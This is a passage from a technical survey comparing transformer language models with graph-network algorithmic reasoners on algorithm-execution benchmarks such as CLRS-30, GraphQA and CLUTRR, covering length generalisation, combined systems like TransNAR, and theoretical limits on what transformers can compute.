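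The designers tested both versions at every size up to 64 that fitted in the context, using five newly drawn sets of 125 instances per size. The models had no worked examples or tools. They were scored by exact match on the final array, so a model could make mistakes in its trace and still get full marks.

Randomised codes helped, but the benefit faded quickly beyond the largest training size, and the models "barely extrapolate at all". Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model given two worked examples in its prompt and no special training, did not match the trained Gemma on any algorithm. Both models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published CLRS-Text scores for newer ones. The only other results on the benchmark seem to be from Bounsi and colleagues' 2024 tests of a combined system.

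CLRS-Text contrasts this result with that of graph networks, which had handled instances four times larger than those in training. It suggests that the cause is token-by-token output. A graph network can predict all its pointers at once, whereas a language model must choose one before writing the next. The paper does not test this explanation. The comparison also mixes two scores, since the graph networks got credit for each correct element and Gemma only for whole answers. Still, graph networks have improved since then, and some of Mohsenvand's get every test instance entirely right.

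A simpler cause may also be that the models give answers of the wrong length. Bounsi and colleagues found that ordinary transformers fail to learn how output length depends on input length, whatever the algorithm. An answer of the wrong length scores zero under exact match, even if the model has learned much of the procedure.

### Complete traces

Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game*, trained a language model that extrapolates far, so token-by-token output cannot be the whole problem. Their method, TAIL, generates training traces with Python programs that record their own execution. Each trace lists every pass through every loop, in order, divided into steps that contain no loops. Before each operation, the trace also includes a copy of the values that the operation needs. A language model can only add to its text, so a value may be thousands of tokens back, and copying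 it first separates finding the value from computing with it.

They applied this to Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 18 tasks. After training on short instances of large-number addition, it got 97% of new short problems right, 92.5% of medium ones and 86.5% of long ones. On eight tasks that they studied more closely, one for each type of algorithm, the trained models kept working on inputs five to ten times longer than those in training. Hua and colleagues then removed one feature of the traces at a time. Accuracy on the long inputs of four of these tasks was:

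| Type of algorithm | Complete TAIL traces | Without small steps | Without full unrolling | Without copied values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 62.0% | 16.0% | 11.2% | 30.8% |
| Recursion | 87.0% | 32.0% | 30.8% | 84.8% |
| Enumeration | 92.6% | 69.0% | 58.8% | 63.6% |
| Divide and conquer | 89.2% | 71.0% | 75.6% | 88.2% |

All these models wrote one token at a time, so the differences must come from the traces. This makes CLRS-Text's sparse format a plausible cause of Gemma's failure but doesn't prove it, because Hua and colleagues used a larger model, trained it task by task and chose different tasks. Training Gemma on complete traces of the CLRS algorithms would test this directly.

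However, complete traces soon become very long. In *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to shorten them. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on execution traces from about 300,000 Python functions. One version wrote out all the variables after every line of the program, and another wrote only those that had changed. A third received only the current state, predicted the next one, and then started again from that prediction.

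On long runs, discarding the history worked much better. For a program that simulates a four-bit binary counter, the version that wrote out everything was right on 4 of 9 inputs, the one that wrote only changes on 5, and the one without history on 8, though nine inputs are too few to estimate success rates reliably. The longest correct run by the version without history had 14,055 steps. With 99.9% accuracy per step and independent errors, the chance of such a run would be less than one in a million, so its error rate on this program must have been far below 0.1%. The steps were probably very repetitive, since a four-bit counter has only sixteen values.

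Keeping the history helped on short programs. The version that wrote out everything predicted the right output for 78.7% of the functions in CruxEval, a set of short Python programs, compared with 73.3% for the version without history. Much of the difference came from programs that step through a string, because a model that can't see the previous step has to count from the start each time instead of moving on to the next character.

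### Solving both halves but not the whole

*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that can solve two short problems can also solve the longer problem they make up. It used small transformers trained from scratch to find shortest routes on grid maps. The model received a start and an end point and wrote the route directly as a string of compass directions. It had first trained on random walks across all the maps, which taught it which points were connected, but it saw shortest routes on only one map.

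On the other maps it found a shortest route more than 90% of the time, provided the route was no longer than those in training. On longer routes its success rate fell sharply, even on the familiar map. Tong and colleagues split each long route into two parts, both short enough to fall within the training range, and gave the model each part separately. For routes of 31 to 40 steps, it solved both parts in 79.6% of cases. Even in those cases, it found the whole route only 58.9% of the time. Adding the 6.1% of all cases in which it got the whole route right but failed on at least one part gives the overall success rate:

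$$0.796 \times 0.589 + 0.061 \approx 0.530$$

A model that could reliably join the parts would have reached at least 79.6%, so most of the loss comes from chaining steps over a longer distance rather than from failures on the parts. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for each correct route, did not raise the maximum performance. Generating ten routes and keeping the shortest improved the scores, but they still fell as routes got longer.

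Adding about 1% more training examples, with routes of 32 and 34 steps, raised success on 30-step routes to nearly 90%. But the model was no longer extrapolating, because 30 steps was now within the range of training lengths. Adding shorter routes helped little, and adding 80-step routes made the model worse.

### Choosing one action at a time

Another approach is to have an ordinary program keep track of the algorithm's state, so the model doesn't have to remember or rewrite it. In Podstawski's *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models* (2026), the model reads the graph and the current state and writes one action, such as the next edge to select. The program then applies the action and gives the model the new state.

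Podstawski trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, separately on each of six algorithms. Three of them ignore edge lengths: breadth-first search, depth-first search, and greedy colouring, which gives each node a colour that none of its neighbours has. The other three use edge lengths. They are Dijkstra's algorithm, and Prim's and Borůvka's methods for finding a minimum spanning tree, which connects all the nodes with the smallest total edge length. There were 900 graphs for training and 150 for testing, with 20 to 30 nodes each, and a run of an algorithm took about 25 steps.

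*Step accuracy* is the share of next actions the model gets right when every state it receives is correct. In a complete rollout, the model builds on its own actions, and the rollout counts as correct only if the final answer matches the reference. Before training, the two models completed none of 1,800 rollouts correctly, and again none of 1,800 when asked to write a short rationale before each action. Some of these failures may be due to unfamiliar conventions, because the prompt specified the format of an action but gave no worked examples, and the reference follows one fixed way of breaking ties.

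After training, both models were reliable on the two searches and much less reliable on the algorithms that use edge lengths. The table compares the success rate of their rollouts with $p^T$, the rate expected if errors were independent, where p is the step accuracy and T is the average number of steps.

| Algorithm | Llama: step accuracy | Llama: predicted rollouts | Llama: actual rollouts | Qwen: step accuracy | Qwen: predicted rollouts | Qwen: actual rollouts |
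|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9% | 97% | 97% | 97.0% | 46% | 95% |
| Depth-first search | 99.8% | 96% | 96% | 97.0% | 46% | 94% |
| Colouring | 98.8% | 73% | 80% | 99.2% | 82% | 86% |
| Borůvka | 92.7% | 16% | 21% | 92.9% | 17% | 25% |
| Dijkstra | 83.5% | 1% | 13% | 86.7% | 3% | 17% |
| Prim | 93.9% | 21% | 41% | 87.7% | 4% | 15% |

For Llama on Borůvka and Dijkstra, the calculations are:

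$$0.927^{24.47} \approx 0.16, \qquad 0.8354^{25.47} \approx 0.01$$

Much of the fall from step accuracy to rollout accuracy is therefore ordinary multiplication.

The actual success rates are mostly higher than predicted because errors cluster. Qwen's breadth-first search is the clearest case. Its step accuracy implies about 115 wrong actions across the 150 test graphs, or 0.77 per graph. If these errors were scattered at random, only 46% of the graphs would be free of them. But only seven rollouts failed, so nearly all the wrong actions must have fallen in a handful of graphs. Errors also cluster whenever some graphs are harder than others. Suppose a model is always right on half the graphs and 94% accurate per step on the rest. Its average step accuracy is 97%, which predicts 47% success over 25 steps, but it would succeed on about 61% of graphs.

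Llama's 13% on Dijkstra is probably also partly due to the scoring. The rollout score depends only on the final answer, so a run can depart from the reference and still end correctly, for example by visiting two equally distant nodes in the opposite order. Podstawski also measured how long runs kept matching the reference action by action. Failed runs first went wrong at about the fourth or fifth step. If the successful 13% had matched at every step, the share of runs still matching, averaged over all steps, would have been roughly a quarter, but it was 15%. Some successful runs must therefore have left the reference path, and these harmless departures explain part of the difference between 1% and 13%.

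Podstawski attributes the greater difficulty of Dijkstra and the spanning-tree methods to repeated comparisons of numbers, in which one bad choice can affect many later ones. The number of steps doesn't explain it, since all six algorithms take about the same number. The failures also start at different points; on Borůvka, Llama's failed runs first went wrong around step 21, near the end. The test graphs were the same size as the training graphs, so these results don't show whether the models could handle larger ones.

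### Small puzzles, then larger ones

Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) did test larger instances in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*. They trained two older and much smaller transformers, T5-small and GPT-2, on four puzzles. In Block World, the player rearranges stacks of labelled blocks by moving one top block at a time. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of counters swap places, and in River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under a rule about who may be left with whom.

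The models learned to predict the next state from the current state and the goal. They trained on puzzles of size N = 1 to 7 and then had to solve complete puzzles of size N = 8 to 10. A run succeeded if it reached the goal using only legal moves, and at most twice the minimum number of them.

| Puzzle | Best score, new puzzles with N = 1–7 | Best score, N = 8–10 | Average shortest solution, N = 7 | Average shortest solution, N = 10 |
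|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block World | 97.3% | 81.0% | 9.1 moves | 8.4 moves |
| Tower of Hanoi | 11.1% | 0% | 127 moves | 1,023 moves |
| Checkers Jumping | 1.1% | 0.1% | 35.9 moves | 65.9 moves |
| River Crossing | 0% | 0% | 4.2 moves | 7.0 moves |

Mannem and colleagues interpret the Block World result as evidence that T5 had learned a general rule. Its success rate fell only gradually, to 84% at N = 8 and 9 and 75% at N = 10. But the larger puzzles didn't need longer solutions, so the result shows that T5 could handle more blocks, not whether it could make more moves in a row.

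GPT-2 solved 24.6% of new Block World puzzles at the training sizes and none of the larger ones. Mannem and colleagues attribute this to its architecture. T5 reads the state and the goal together, whereas GPT-2 processes each token using only earlier ones, so it processed the state without using the goal, which came after it. This is plausible, but the two models were also pretrained on different text. Pretraining mattered a great deal, since a T5 trained only on the puzzles solved no Block World puzzles.

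Mannem and colleagues use the same formula, $p^T$, to explain the differences between puzzles. It fits Tower of Hanoi, whose shortest solution roughly doubles in length with each added disk. Even at 99.9% accuracy per step, a model would complete the 1,023 moves for ten disks only 36% of the time. The formula cannot explain the results on River Crossing, which has shorter solutions than Block World. For that puzzle, they point to the safety rule, which requires the model to check everyone on both banks after each move.

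They also call the formula an upper bound, arguing that one error makes the next more likely. Podstawski's results contradict this. Once a run has gone wrong, further errors don't change the outcome, and if errors cluster in the same runs, more runs have none. Success would fall below $p^T$ if a model became less accurate as the run went on, even before its first mistake. Sinha and colleagues did find that step accuracy fell over long runs. Scaling up the models did not reduce the effect of their own earlier errors, but writing out intermediate reasoning did.

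The Tower of Hanoi result is weak evidence. There are only six puzzles for each number of disks, one for each choice of starting and target peg, which makes 42 puzzles for one to seven disks. Validation used nine of them, leaving 33 for training. The only validation puzzle T5 solved had one disk and needed one move.

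## Direct comparisons and combined systems

Few studies give a language model and a graph network the same problems, and those that do rarely compare them on equal terms. One model may be able to run code when the other cannot, or may have been trained on far more data. Other researchers have combined the two, using the language model to read the text and the graph network to do the computation.

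### GPT-4 with Python on CLRS-30

McLeish, Schwarzschild and Goldstein (2024), in *Benchmarking ChatGPT on Algorithmic Reasoning*, turned the CLRS-30 problems into written prompts and gave them to the November 2023 preview version of GPT-4. GPT-4 could write Python programs, run them in a code interpreter and read their output.

Most of the prompts give only the algorithm's name and the raw input, with a brief description where the name is ambiguous. One, for example, asks GPT-4 to perform bubble sort on a list of decimals and output the order of the indices. None contains hints or worked examples. The prompts also include "I cannot run code", presumably so that GPT-4 would run its programs itself instead of handing them to the user. McLeish and colleagues did little to adapt the data. The string-matching problems, for example, keep the encoding made for GNNs, in which each letter is a list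 such as [0, 1, 0, 0]. GPT-4 had one attempt at each problem and got no feedback.

In a published quicksort example, GPT-4 worked through the first partition in words, then wrote a Python program for the rest and returned the correct order. The score would be the same whether the program ran quicksort or called Python's built-in sorting function.

On the larger test problems, GPT-4 with a code interpreter beat the published GNN scores on 24 of the 30 algorithms. Those scores came from Triplet-GMPNN and the best network in a 2023 paper by Mirjanić and colleagues. Two open language models without an interpreter, Llama-2-70B and Zephyr-7B, did much worse, even on the smaller problems. The interpreter probably explains much of that gap, since Tong, Feng and colleagues found that models solve far more problems when a computer runs their programs.

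GPT-4 was weak on dynamic programming. Two of its worst results were on optimal binary search trees and matrix chain order, which finds the order for multiplying a series of matrices that takes the fewest operations. McLeish and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the large tables of intermediate choices that these algorithms fill in, and suspect it had trouble handling them without error. On task scheduling, it often lost marks for using a different method from the one requested, and it lost others for breaking ties differently from the benchmark.

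The breakdown of right and wrong answers uses only ten test examples per problem. The comparison with GNNs favours GPT-4 because it leaves out cases in which GPT-4 replied with a question or OpenAI's system failed.

McLeish and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem. Descriptions of these algorithms, worked examples and exact implementations were very likely in GPT-4's training data, so its scores may not measure out-of-distribution performance at all. A correct bubble-sort program works on 64 numbers as well as on 16, so for GPT-4 the larger instances mainly test whether it can write a familiar program and pass it the data. McLeish and colleagues did not intend their result as a baseline for small networks to beat, and note that those networks need orders of magnitude less training.

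GNNs have also improved. The best of 2026 average about 97% on CLRS-30, far above Triplet-GMPNN, so the count of 24 out of 30 is no longer an accurate measure of the gap.

A Python library can solve many classical graph problems individually. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines up to four problems into one task, which makes it harder for a model to succeed with a familiar program. Going from one problem to four lowered the LLMs' scores by about 20 percentage points on average.

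### GPT-6 Astra without tools

Only one published test seems to have compared a current reasoning model with a current NAR on identical instances. On 13 November 2026, Mohsenvand gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra questions on eight CLRS-30 algorithms: insertion sort, binary search, quickselect, breadth-first search, depth-first search, Bellman-Ford, Prim and longest common subsequence. Each algorithm had eight inputs of 16 items and eight of 64, in the CLRS-Text format, with two worked examples of the same size. The model could reason at length but had no tools. It answered all 64 of the smaller questions and 63 of the 64 larger ones exactly right.

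This small test is an exception to the lack of CLRS-Text results for models newer than 2024. GPT-6 Astra did far better than Gemini 1.5 Flash, although it too writes one token at a time. Its answers were long, ranging from 3,759 to 23,575 tokens on the larger graph problems.

Mohsenvand scored the pair layer on the same inputs, but eight inputs per algorithm are too few to rank the two systems. A model that is right 70% of the time would still get eight in a row about 6% of the time. The full official test measures the pair layer better. Over these eight algorithms, the general block averages 95.7% of elements correct, or 99.1% if the version that rebuilds its state handles depth-first search. On the larger questions, 63 of GPT-6 Astra's 64 answers had no errors, so its element score is at least 98.4%, and neither system is clearly more accurate.

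The pair layer and GPT-6 Astra differ far more in cost. The pair layer takes 90 milliseconds per answer on a laptop, while the 128 questions to GPT-6 Astra cost between $22 and $32 (roughly 17 to 25 cents each). The layer was trained only on instances of 16 items or fewer. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what sizes GPT-6 Astra was trained on, and the official test inputs are public, so its result is good evidence that it can solve these problems but not that it generalises to new sizes.

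### The same small graphs for everyone

Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024) made the amounts of training data more equal in *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*. They used GraphQA, a set of simple questions about random graphs of 5 to 20 nodes, and trained 60-million-weight transformers from scratch on the same number of graphs as three GNNs. They also fine-tuned T5, a pretrained Google language model with 11 billion weights, on 1,000 graphs per task.

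The three GNNs differ in how a node combines its neighbours' messages. A graph convolutional network (GCN) takes a weighted average, and a graph isomorphism network (GIN) takes a sum. A message-passing neural network (MPNN) is a more general design that also learns how to compute each message. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on 1,000 and on 100,000 examples:

| Model | Connectivity, 1,000 | Connectivity, 100,000 | Shortest path, 1,000 | Shortest path, 100,000 | Node degree, 1,000 | Node degree, 100,000 | Cycle check, 1,000 | Cycle check, 100,000 |
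|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.8 | 83.8 | 50.2 | 55.0 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| MPNN | 94.0 | 94.4 | 66.8 | 72.6 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| GIN | 93.8 | 94.0 | 54.0 | 58.6 | 36.2 | 37.8 | 98.8 | 83.2 |
| 60M transformer | 92.9 | 98.0 | 57.4 | 97.1 | 31.6 | 91.7 | 97.1 | 98.0 |
| Fine-tuned T5 | 98.4 | – | 92.8 | – | 68.8 | – | 98.0 | – |

On connectivity, the task of deciding whether a path joins two nodes, two of the GNNs did slightly better than the small transformer with 1,000 training examples. With 100,000, the transformer moved ahead while the GNNs barely improved. The change was much larger on shortest path, the task of finding the length of the shortest route. The paper's text states that the MPNN beats the small transformer on this task even with more training data, but its figures show the opposite, with the MPNN at 72.6% and the transformer at 97.1%.

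Sanford and colleagues attribute the pattern to how far information has to travel, and support this explanation with theorems about both kinds of network. In a GNN of this type, a message crosses one edge per layer, so information from a distant node needs many layers to arrive. A transformer's attention can connect any two tokens in one layer, but the transformer needs more examples to learn which connections matter.

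The MPNN's restriction to neighbours helps when the answer depends only on them. With 1,000 training graphs, the MPNN learned node degree (the number of edges at a node) almost perfectly, while the transformer got fewer than a third right. The MPNN also did better on cycle check, the task of deciding whether the graph contains a loop. The shortest loop in a GraphQA graph is nearly always a triangle, so a network can usually find the answer from the nodes and edges near each node, even though loops in general can be very long.

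The GCN scored exactly 83.2% on cycle check with both training sets, and the GIN got the same score with the larger one, most likely because these networks gave the more common answer every time. The GCN's repeated 83.8% on connectivity probably has the same cause. If so, the best result for a prompted LLM on that task, 84.9%, is only 1.1 percentage points better than always giving the more common answer.

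Sanford and colleagues took the scores for the prompted LLMs from an earlier paper. Those LLMs had no training on the tasks, and the best of five prompting methods gave 40.4% on shortest path and 29.2% on node degree. The models are older, so these scores are no guide to how current ones would perform. The trained transformers did much better, but they were trained on up to 100,000 examples of each task.

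The choice of GNN mattered as much as the choice between a GNN and a transformer. On the node degree task, the best GNN scored ten times as high as the worst. The GNNs also did not do well on every simple task. After training on 1,000 examples, none counted a graph's edges correctly more than 16.2% of the time, while the small transformer was always correct.

This experiment is the fairest comparison of architectures, but it does not compare LLMs with NARs. The small transformer never learned to read ordinary text, and the GNNs are general-purpose networks that were not trained to imitate an algorithm's steps. Training and test graphs also came from the same range of sizes, so the experiment did not test size generalisation.

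### TransNAR: a language model that reads a GNN's states

Sanford and colleagues also list scores for GraphToken, an earlier system that passes a GNN's output to an LLM as extra tokens. It reached 96.2% on node degree but only 63.8% on shortest path. Bounsi and colleagues' TransNAR connects the two networks more closely by letting every token attend to every node of the graph.

TransNAR starts with a Triplet-GMPNN already trained on all thirty CLRS-30 algorithms. Bounsi and colleagues then freeze its weights because further training could destroy its ability to handle larger inputs. The transformer receives each problem as text, while the GNN receives the same problem as a graph and runs the algorithm on its own.

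Between the transformer's usual layers, Bounsi and colleagues insert layers of *cross-attention*. Ordinary attention lets each token gather information from other tokens, while cross-attention lets it gather information from the GNN's nodes. With one row per token in the matrix Θ and one row per node in the matrix G, the computation is

$$T^{\text{new}} = \text{FFN}\left(\text{softmax}\left(\frac{(\Theta Q)(GK)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) GV\right)$$

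Q, K and V are learned matrices, and d is the length of the vectors that Q and K produce. The product of ΘQ and the transpose of GK contains one score for each pair of a token and a node. As in FloydNet, softmax turns the scores into weights, here for averaging the node information in GV. FFN is a small network that processes the result.

If the system has to sort [5 2 4 3 1], the GNN's state for the node holding 1 should record that 1 comes first in the sorted list. When the transformer is about to write the first number of the answer, a useful query from the current token would give that node nearly all the attention weight. The transformer could then write "1" without sorting the list itself.

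The GNN also keeps states for pairs of nodes, and a second cross-attention attends to these pair states. Information flows only from the graph to the text. If the transformer is pretrained, a gate on the new layers starts closed, so the model at first behaves as it did without them and takes in the GNN's information gradually.

The transformer was small, with 70 million parameters, six layers and a context window of 2,048 tokens. Bounsi and colleagues trained one version from pretrained weights and another from random weights, each with and without the GNN. They give the training sizes as "[4, 8] and 12", and the size of their data set suggests that this means every size from 4 to 8, plus 12. They tested at sizes 12, 10 (between the training sizes) and 14 (beyond them). Besides the element score, they recorded a *shape score*, for whether the answer has the right dimensions, and a *parse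 score*, for whether it is free of illegal characters.

TransNAR beat the plain transformer on most algorithms at all three problem sizes, and by more than 20 percentage points in several of the eight families at sizes outside the training set. It also scored reasonably on Graham scan, Jarvis march and Prim's algorithm where the plain transformer scored close to zero. Much of the improvement came from TransNAR producing answers of the right shape far more often, though not always. The improvement depended on the randomised position codes that also helped Gemma 2B, and without them TransNAR stayed near zero wherever the plain transformer did.

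TransNAR failed to beat the plain transformer on binary search, minimum, quickselect and maximum subarray. In all four, the answer is a position in a list. Bounsi and colleagues suspect that the model cannot handle lists whose last position is new to it. Unfamiliar positions cannot be the whole problem, since the model also fails on lists of 10, and the training lists of 12 include all of those positions. The researchers also suggest that the cross-attention may have trouble decoding the GNN's final states, and that letting the transformer's earlier layers read states from earlier in the GNN's run might help.

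The gains are real, but size 14 tests extrapolation only for the transformer. The GNN had trained on instances of up to 16 items, which covers every test size. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to read answers from a GNN already trained to compute them at those sizes. It does not test whether the combination works on instances larger than those either model was trained on. Bounsi and colleagues also compare TransNAR with the transformer alone, but not with the GNN alone. A short program that printed the GNN's answers as text might have scored as well or better.

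TransNAR also needs a graph version of every problem. CLRS-Text can easily supply one because its text is derived from graphs, but ordinary written questions don't come with graphs. *Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries* (2024) objects that relying on a supplied graph skips the important problem of turning language into a suitable structure. It also points out that a GNN that has learned an algorithm from examples is not guaranteed to be correct, and proposes compiling algorithms directly into network components instead. Bounsi and colleagues acknowledge the need for a graph as a limitation and suggest training an ordinary transformer to imitate TransNAR, so that the finished model would need only text.

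*Neural Algorithmic Reasoners informed Large Language Model for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the design to a planning problem in which several agents must reach their goals on a grid without colliding. At each time step, the LLM reads a description of the map and proposes a move for every agent. A GNN encodes the same situation. It was trained to imitate Conflict-Based Search, a planner that finds optimal routes but needs a lot of computation. Three rounds of cross-attention then combine the LLM's output with the GNN's states to produce the actual moves. The LLM and GNN stay frozen while the cross-attention is trained, which takes only a few thousand steps.

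Feng and colleagues report that this system clearly outperforms earlier LLM-based methods. But the GNN learns to choose moves on its own before they connect it to the LLM, so this result does not show that the LLM contributes much. Comparing the system with the GNN alone would test that better. Like TransNAR, the system also still needs the map in a structured form.

### Chaining family relations from text

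Mohsenvand tried to remove that requirement by building the graph from the text a language model reads. The experiments placed the cold version of the pair layer beside a frozen Qwen2.5-7B. In the simpler experiment, the text states who is whose parent, in sentences such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker", and asks whether one person is an ancestor of another.

The system first identifies when two sentences mention the same person by comparing the language model's initial vectors for the names, which amounts to matching the names. To determine which person in each sentence is the parent, it then runs the language model on the sentence twice, once followed by "Therefore, the parent is" and once by "Therefore, the child is", and compares how strongly the model predicts each name. A majority vote over all sentences with the same wording corrects occasional mistakes.

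The pair layer receives these facts and joins them. If A is a parent of B and B is a parent of C, it can record that A is an ancestor of C. Each further loop can double the length of the chains, just as each layer of FloydNet can double the length of routes, so ten loops are enough for chains of up to 1,024 links. Mohsenvand trained the layer only on the yes-or-no answers, with texts of at most 16 statements in six wordings. The test texts also used two new wordings.

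The combined system answered every test question correctly, in texts of up to 1,000 statements and in all six training runs. Qwen2.5-7B alone got 74% right with 16 statements, was at chance from 64 statements onwards, and got 44% right with 1,000. It made only two errors reading 24,192 single sentences, so its difficulty was in chaining them. Without the majority vote, the combined system still got 99% right at 1,000 statements, and its only errors involved a misread sentence.

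Mohsenvand also proved that every layer that had learned the task is correct for texts of any length, provided the input facts are right and the family tree has no loops. The proof is possible because the trained layer amounts to a finite table, which a computer can check in full.

The comparison with Qwen alone somewhat exaggerates the benefit. Qwen had to answer yes or no without writing out any reasoning, and it did not get the matched names or the majority vote. Once a system has those, finding an ancestor is a simple graph search that a few lines of ordinary code could perform. The problem therefore didn't need a neural network, and the achievement is that the layer learned an exact method from answers alone.

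CLUTRR, a set of short family stories written by crowdworkers, is a harder test because the sentences are less regular. Each story links two people through a chain of 2 to 10 stated relations, and the system must work out how the two are related. There are twenty kinds of relation, such as aunt or grandson. Mohsenvand trained the system on chains of 2 to 4 relations and tested it on 1,048 stories with chains of up to 10.

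In the first version, Qwen named the relation between each pair of people mentioned near each other, or answered "unknown", and the layer treated each relation as a definite fact. This hardly helped. Qwen got 88.6% of the stated relations right, but it named a relation for 31% of the pairs that the story did not relate, and these false facts spread through the chains.

The second version kept Qwen's probability p for each relation and gave the relation a cost of −ln p. The costs of a chain add up, and the cheapest chain determines the answer. For example, two relations with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 have a total cost of

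$$-\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.8 \approx 0.33$$

while a single relation with probability 0.6 costs 0.51. The system prefers the chain of two. In the third version, Mohsenvand also trained a small map with about 75,000 weights to extract the relations from Qwen's internal state, using only the correct answers to the stories.

| System | CLUTRR stories answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B alone, reasoning step by step | 33.3% |
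| With the pair layer, definite facts | 34.6% |
| With the pair layer, costs | 56.5% |
| With the pair layer, costs and trained reading | 64.6% |
| Pair layer given each story's graph | 99.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o, without hand-written rules | 57.6–61.9% |
| GPT-4o, with rules written by experts | 67.7% |
| GPT-5, asked directly | 73.2% |

The figures for the Llama and GPT models come from a separate paper that used the same test stories. With the pair layer, a 7-billion-parameter model outperforms one ten times its size, but GPT-5, the best reasoning model in the comparison, does better still without the layer. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, so current reasoning models probably lead by more.

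When given each story's graph, the layer was right on 1,039 of the 1,048 stories (99.1%), but its accuracy was about 35 percentage points lower when it worked from the text. Nearly all the remaining difficulty on CLUTRR therefore lies in turning language into a structure. TransNAR skips that step, so the result supports the objection to it. The 99.1% is slightly optimistic because Mohsenvand tested four earlier versions of the graph-based training on the same stories before choosing the last.

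Training the reading step improved the answers but made the reading less faithful. The trained map named 76.5% to 79.1% of the stated relations correctly, compared with 88.6% for Qwen's own reading. It had begun to use some relation names outside their ordinary meanings, in ways that led the layer to the right answer. Someone inspecting the resulting graph to check the system's reasoning would often find relations that are not in the story.

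### What differs between the two sides

None of these studies compares an LLM with a NAR while keeping everything else equal. GPT-4 and the GNNs differed so much in tools and training data that GPT-4's lead cannot be credited to its architecture. GPT-6 Astra had no tools, but its training data are unknown and it used far more computation per answer. The 60-million-weight transformer and the MPNN are the most evenly matched pair, though neither is an LLM or a NAR. For TransNAR and CLUTRR, the table compares the language model alone with the combined system.

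| | GPT-4 and GNNs on CLRS-30 | GPT-6 Astra and the pair layer | Transformers and GNNs on GraphQA | Transformer and TransNAR | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen with the pair layer on CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | GPT-4: web-scale data, very likely including the algorithms; GNNs: CLRS-30 only | Astra: undisclosed; layer: 400,000 instances per algorithm | Same number of graphs for both; T5 also pretrained on text | Same text for both; TransNAR's GNN also trained on CLRS-30 | Alone: no CLUTRR training; combined: answers to the training stories |
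| Compute | Orders of magnitude more training for GPT-4 | Astra: thousands of tokens per graph answer; layer: 90 milliseconds on a laptop | Small transformer: 60 million weights, a million training steps; T5: 11 billion weights | TransNAR also runs the GNN and cross-attention | Alone: up to 768 tokens of reasoning; combined: one reading per nearby pair of names, then the layer |
| Input format | GPT-4: text and files; GNNs: graphs | Astra: text; layer: graphs | Transformers: tokens; GNNs: graphs | Transformer: text; TransNAR: text and graph | Text for both; the system builds the layer's graph from it |
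| Traces | GPT-4: none supplied; Triplet-GMPNN: trained on them | Astra: writes its own reasoning; layer: none | None in training | None in the text; GNN pretrained on them | Alone: writes its own reasoning; layer: none |
| Tools | GPT-4: Python; GNNs: none | None | None | None, apart from TransNAR's built-in GNN | None, apart from the layer |
| Score | Element score; some failed GPT-4 runs left out | Exact answers reported for Astra; element score for the layer's full test | Share of correct answers | Element score, zero for a wrong shape | Share of correct answers |
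| Sizes | GNNs: trained at 16, tested at 64; GPT-4: training sizes unknown | Layer: trained up to 16, tested at 64; Astra: training sizes unknown | 5 to 20 nodes in training and testing | Transformer: trained up to 12; GNN: up to 16; tested at 10, 12 and 14 | Layer: trained on 2 to 4 relations; both tested on 2 to 10 |

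## What theory says each kind of network can compute

Proving whether any choice of weights would let a network of a given shape solve a problem can separate the architecture's limits from the effects of training and tools. If no such weights exist, more training cannot help, but training may fail to find them even when they do exist.

### Transformers that answer at once

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens at once. If the transformer has to answer without writing anything first, it can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the input. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey the consequences in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. If the network's numbers have about log n bits for an input of n tokens, it can compute only what a fixed-depth circuit of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can compute. This class is called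 TC⁰. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ excludes connectivity (whether a path joins two nodes), but nobody has proved this.

Transformers can solve connectivity if the number of layers can grow slowly with the size of the input. Sanford and colleagues sorted graph problems into three classes by the size of transformer that can solve them. In the table, N is the number of nodes plus edges, and width is the length of the vector the network keeps for each token.

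| Class | Examples | Sufficient depth | Sufficient width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Counting nodes or edges, node degree, checking for an edge | One layer | Proportional to log N |
| Parallelizable | Connectivity, cycle check, minimum spanning forest | Proportional to log N | $N^{\varepsilon}$, for any fixed ε above 0 |
| Search | Shortest path, diameter, directed reachability | Proportional to log N | $N^{1/2+\varepsilon}$ |

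For some parallelizable tasks, the proof also adds "pause" tokens to the input. These carry no information but let the network do more computation.

The results come from showing that a transformer can imitate a cluster of computers, each with little memory, that exchange messages in rounds. If the cluster needs R rounds, the transformer needs a number of layers proportional to R. For parallelizable tasks, logarithmic depth is also necessary if, as is commonly conjectured, such a cluster needs about log n rounds to distinguish one ring of n nodes from two rings of n/2. A separate proof shows, without this conjecture, that a one-layer transformer cannot solve connectivity, cycle check or shortest path unless its width grows almost in proportion to N.

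The depth requirement applies only to narrow networks. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and Bechler-Speicher, 2025) proved that a fixed depth is enough for many graph problems if the width grows in proportion to the graph's size. Other problems need the width to grow with the square of that size. Sanford and colleagues assume that the small networks between attention layers can compute any function. This strengthens their impossibility results, but it means their positive results overstate what a real transformer can compute.

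### Doubling the reach

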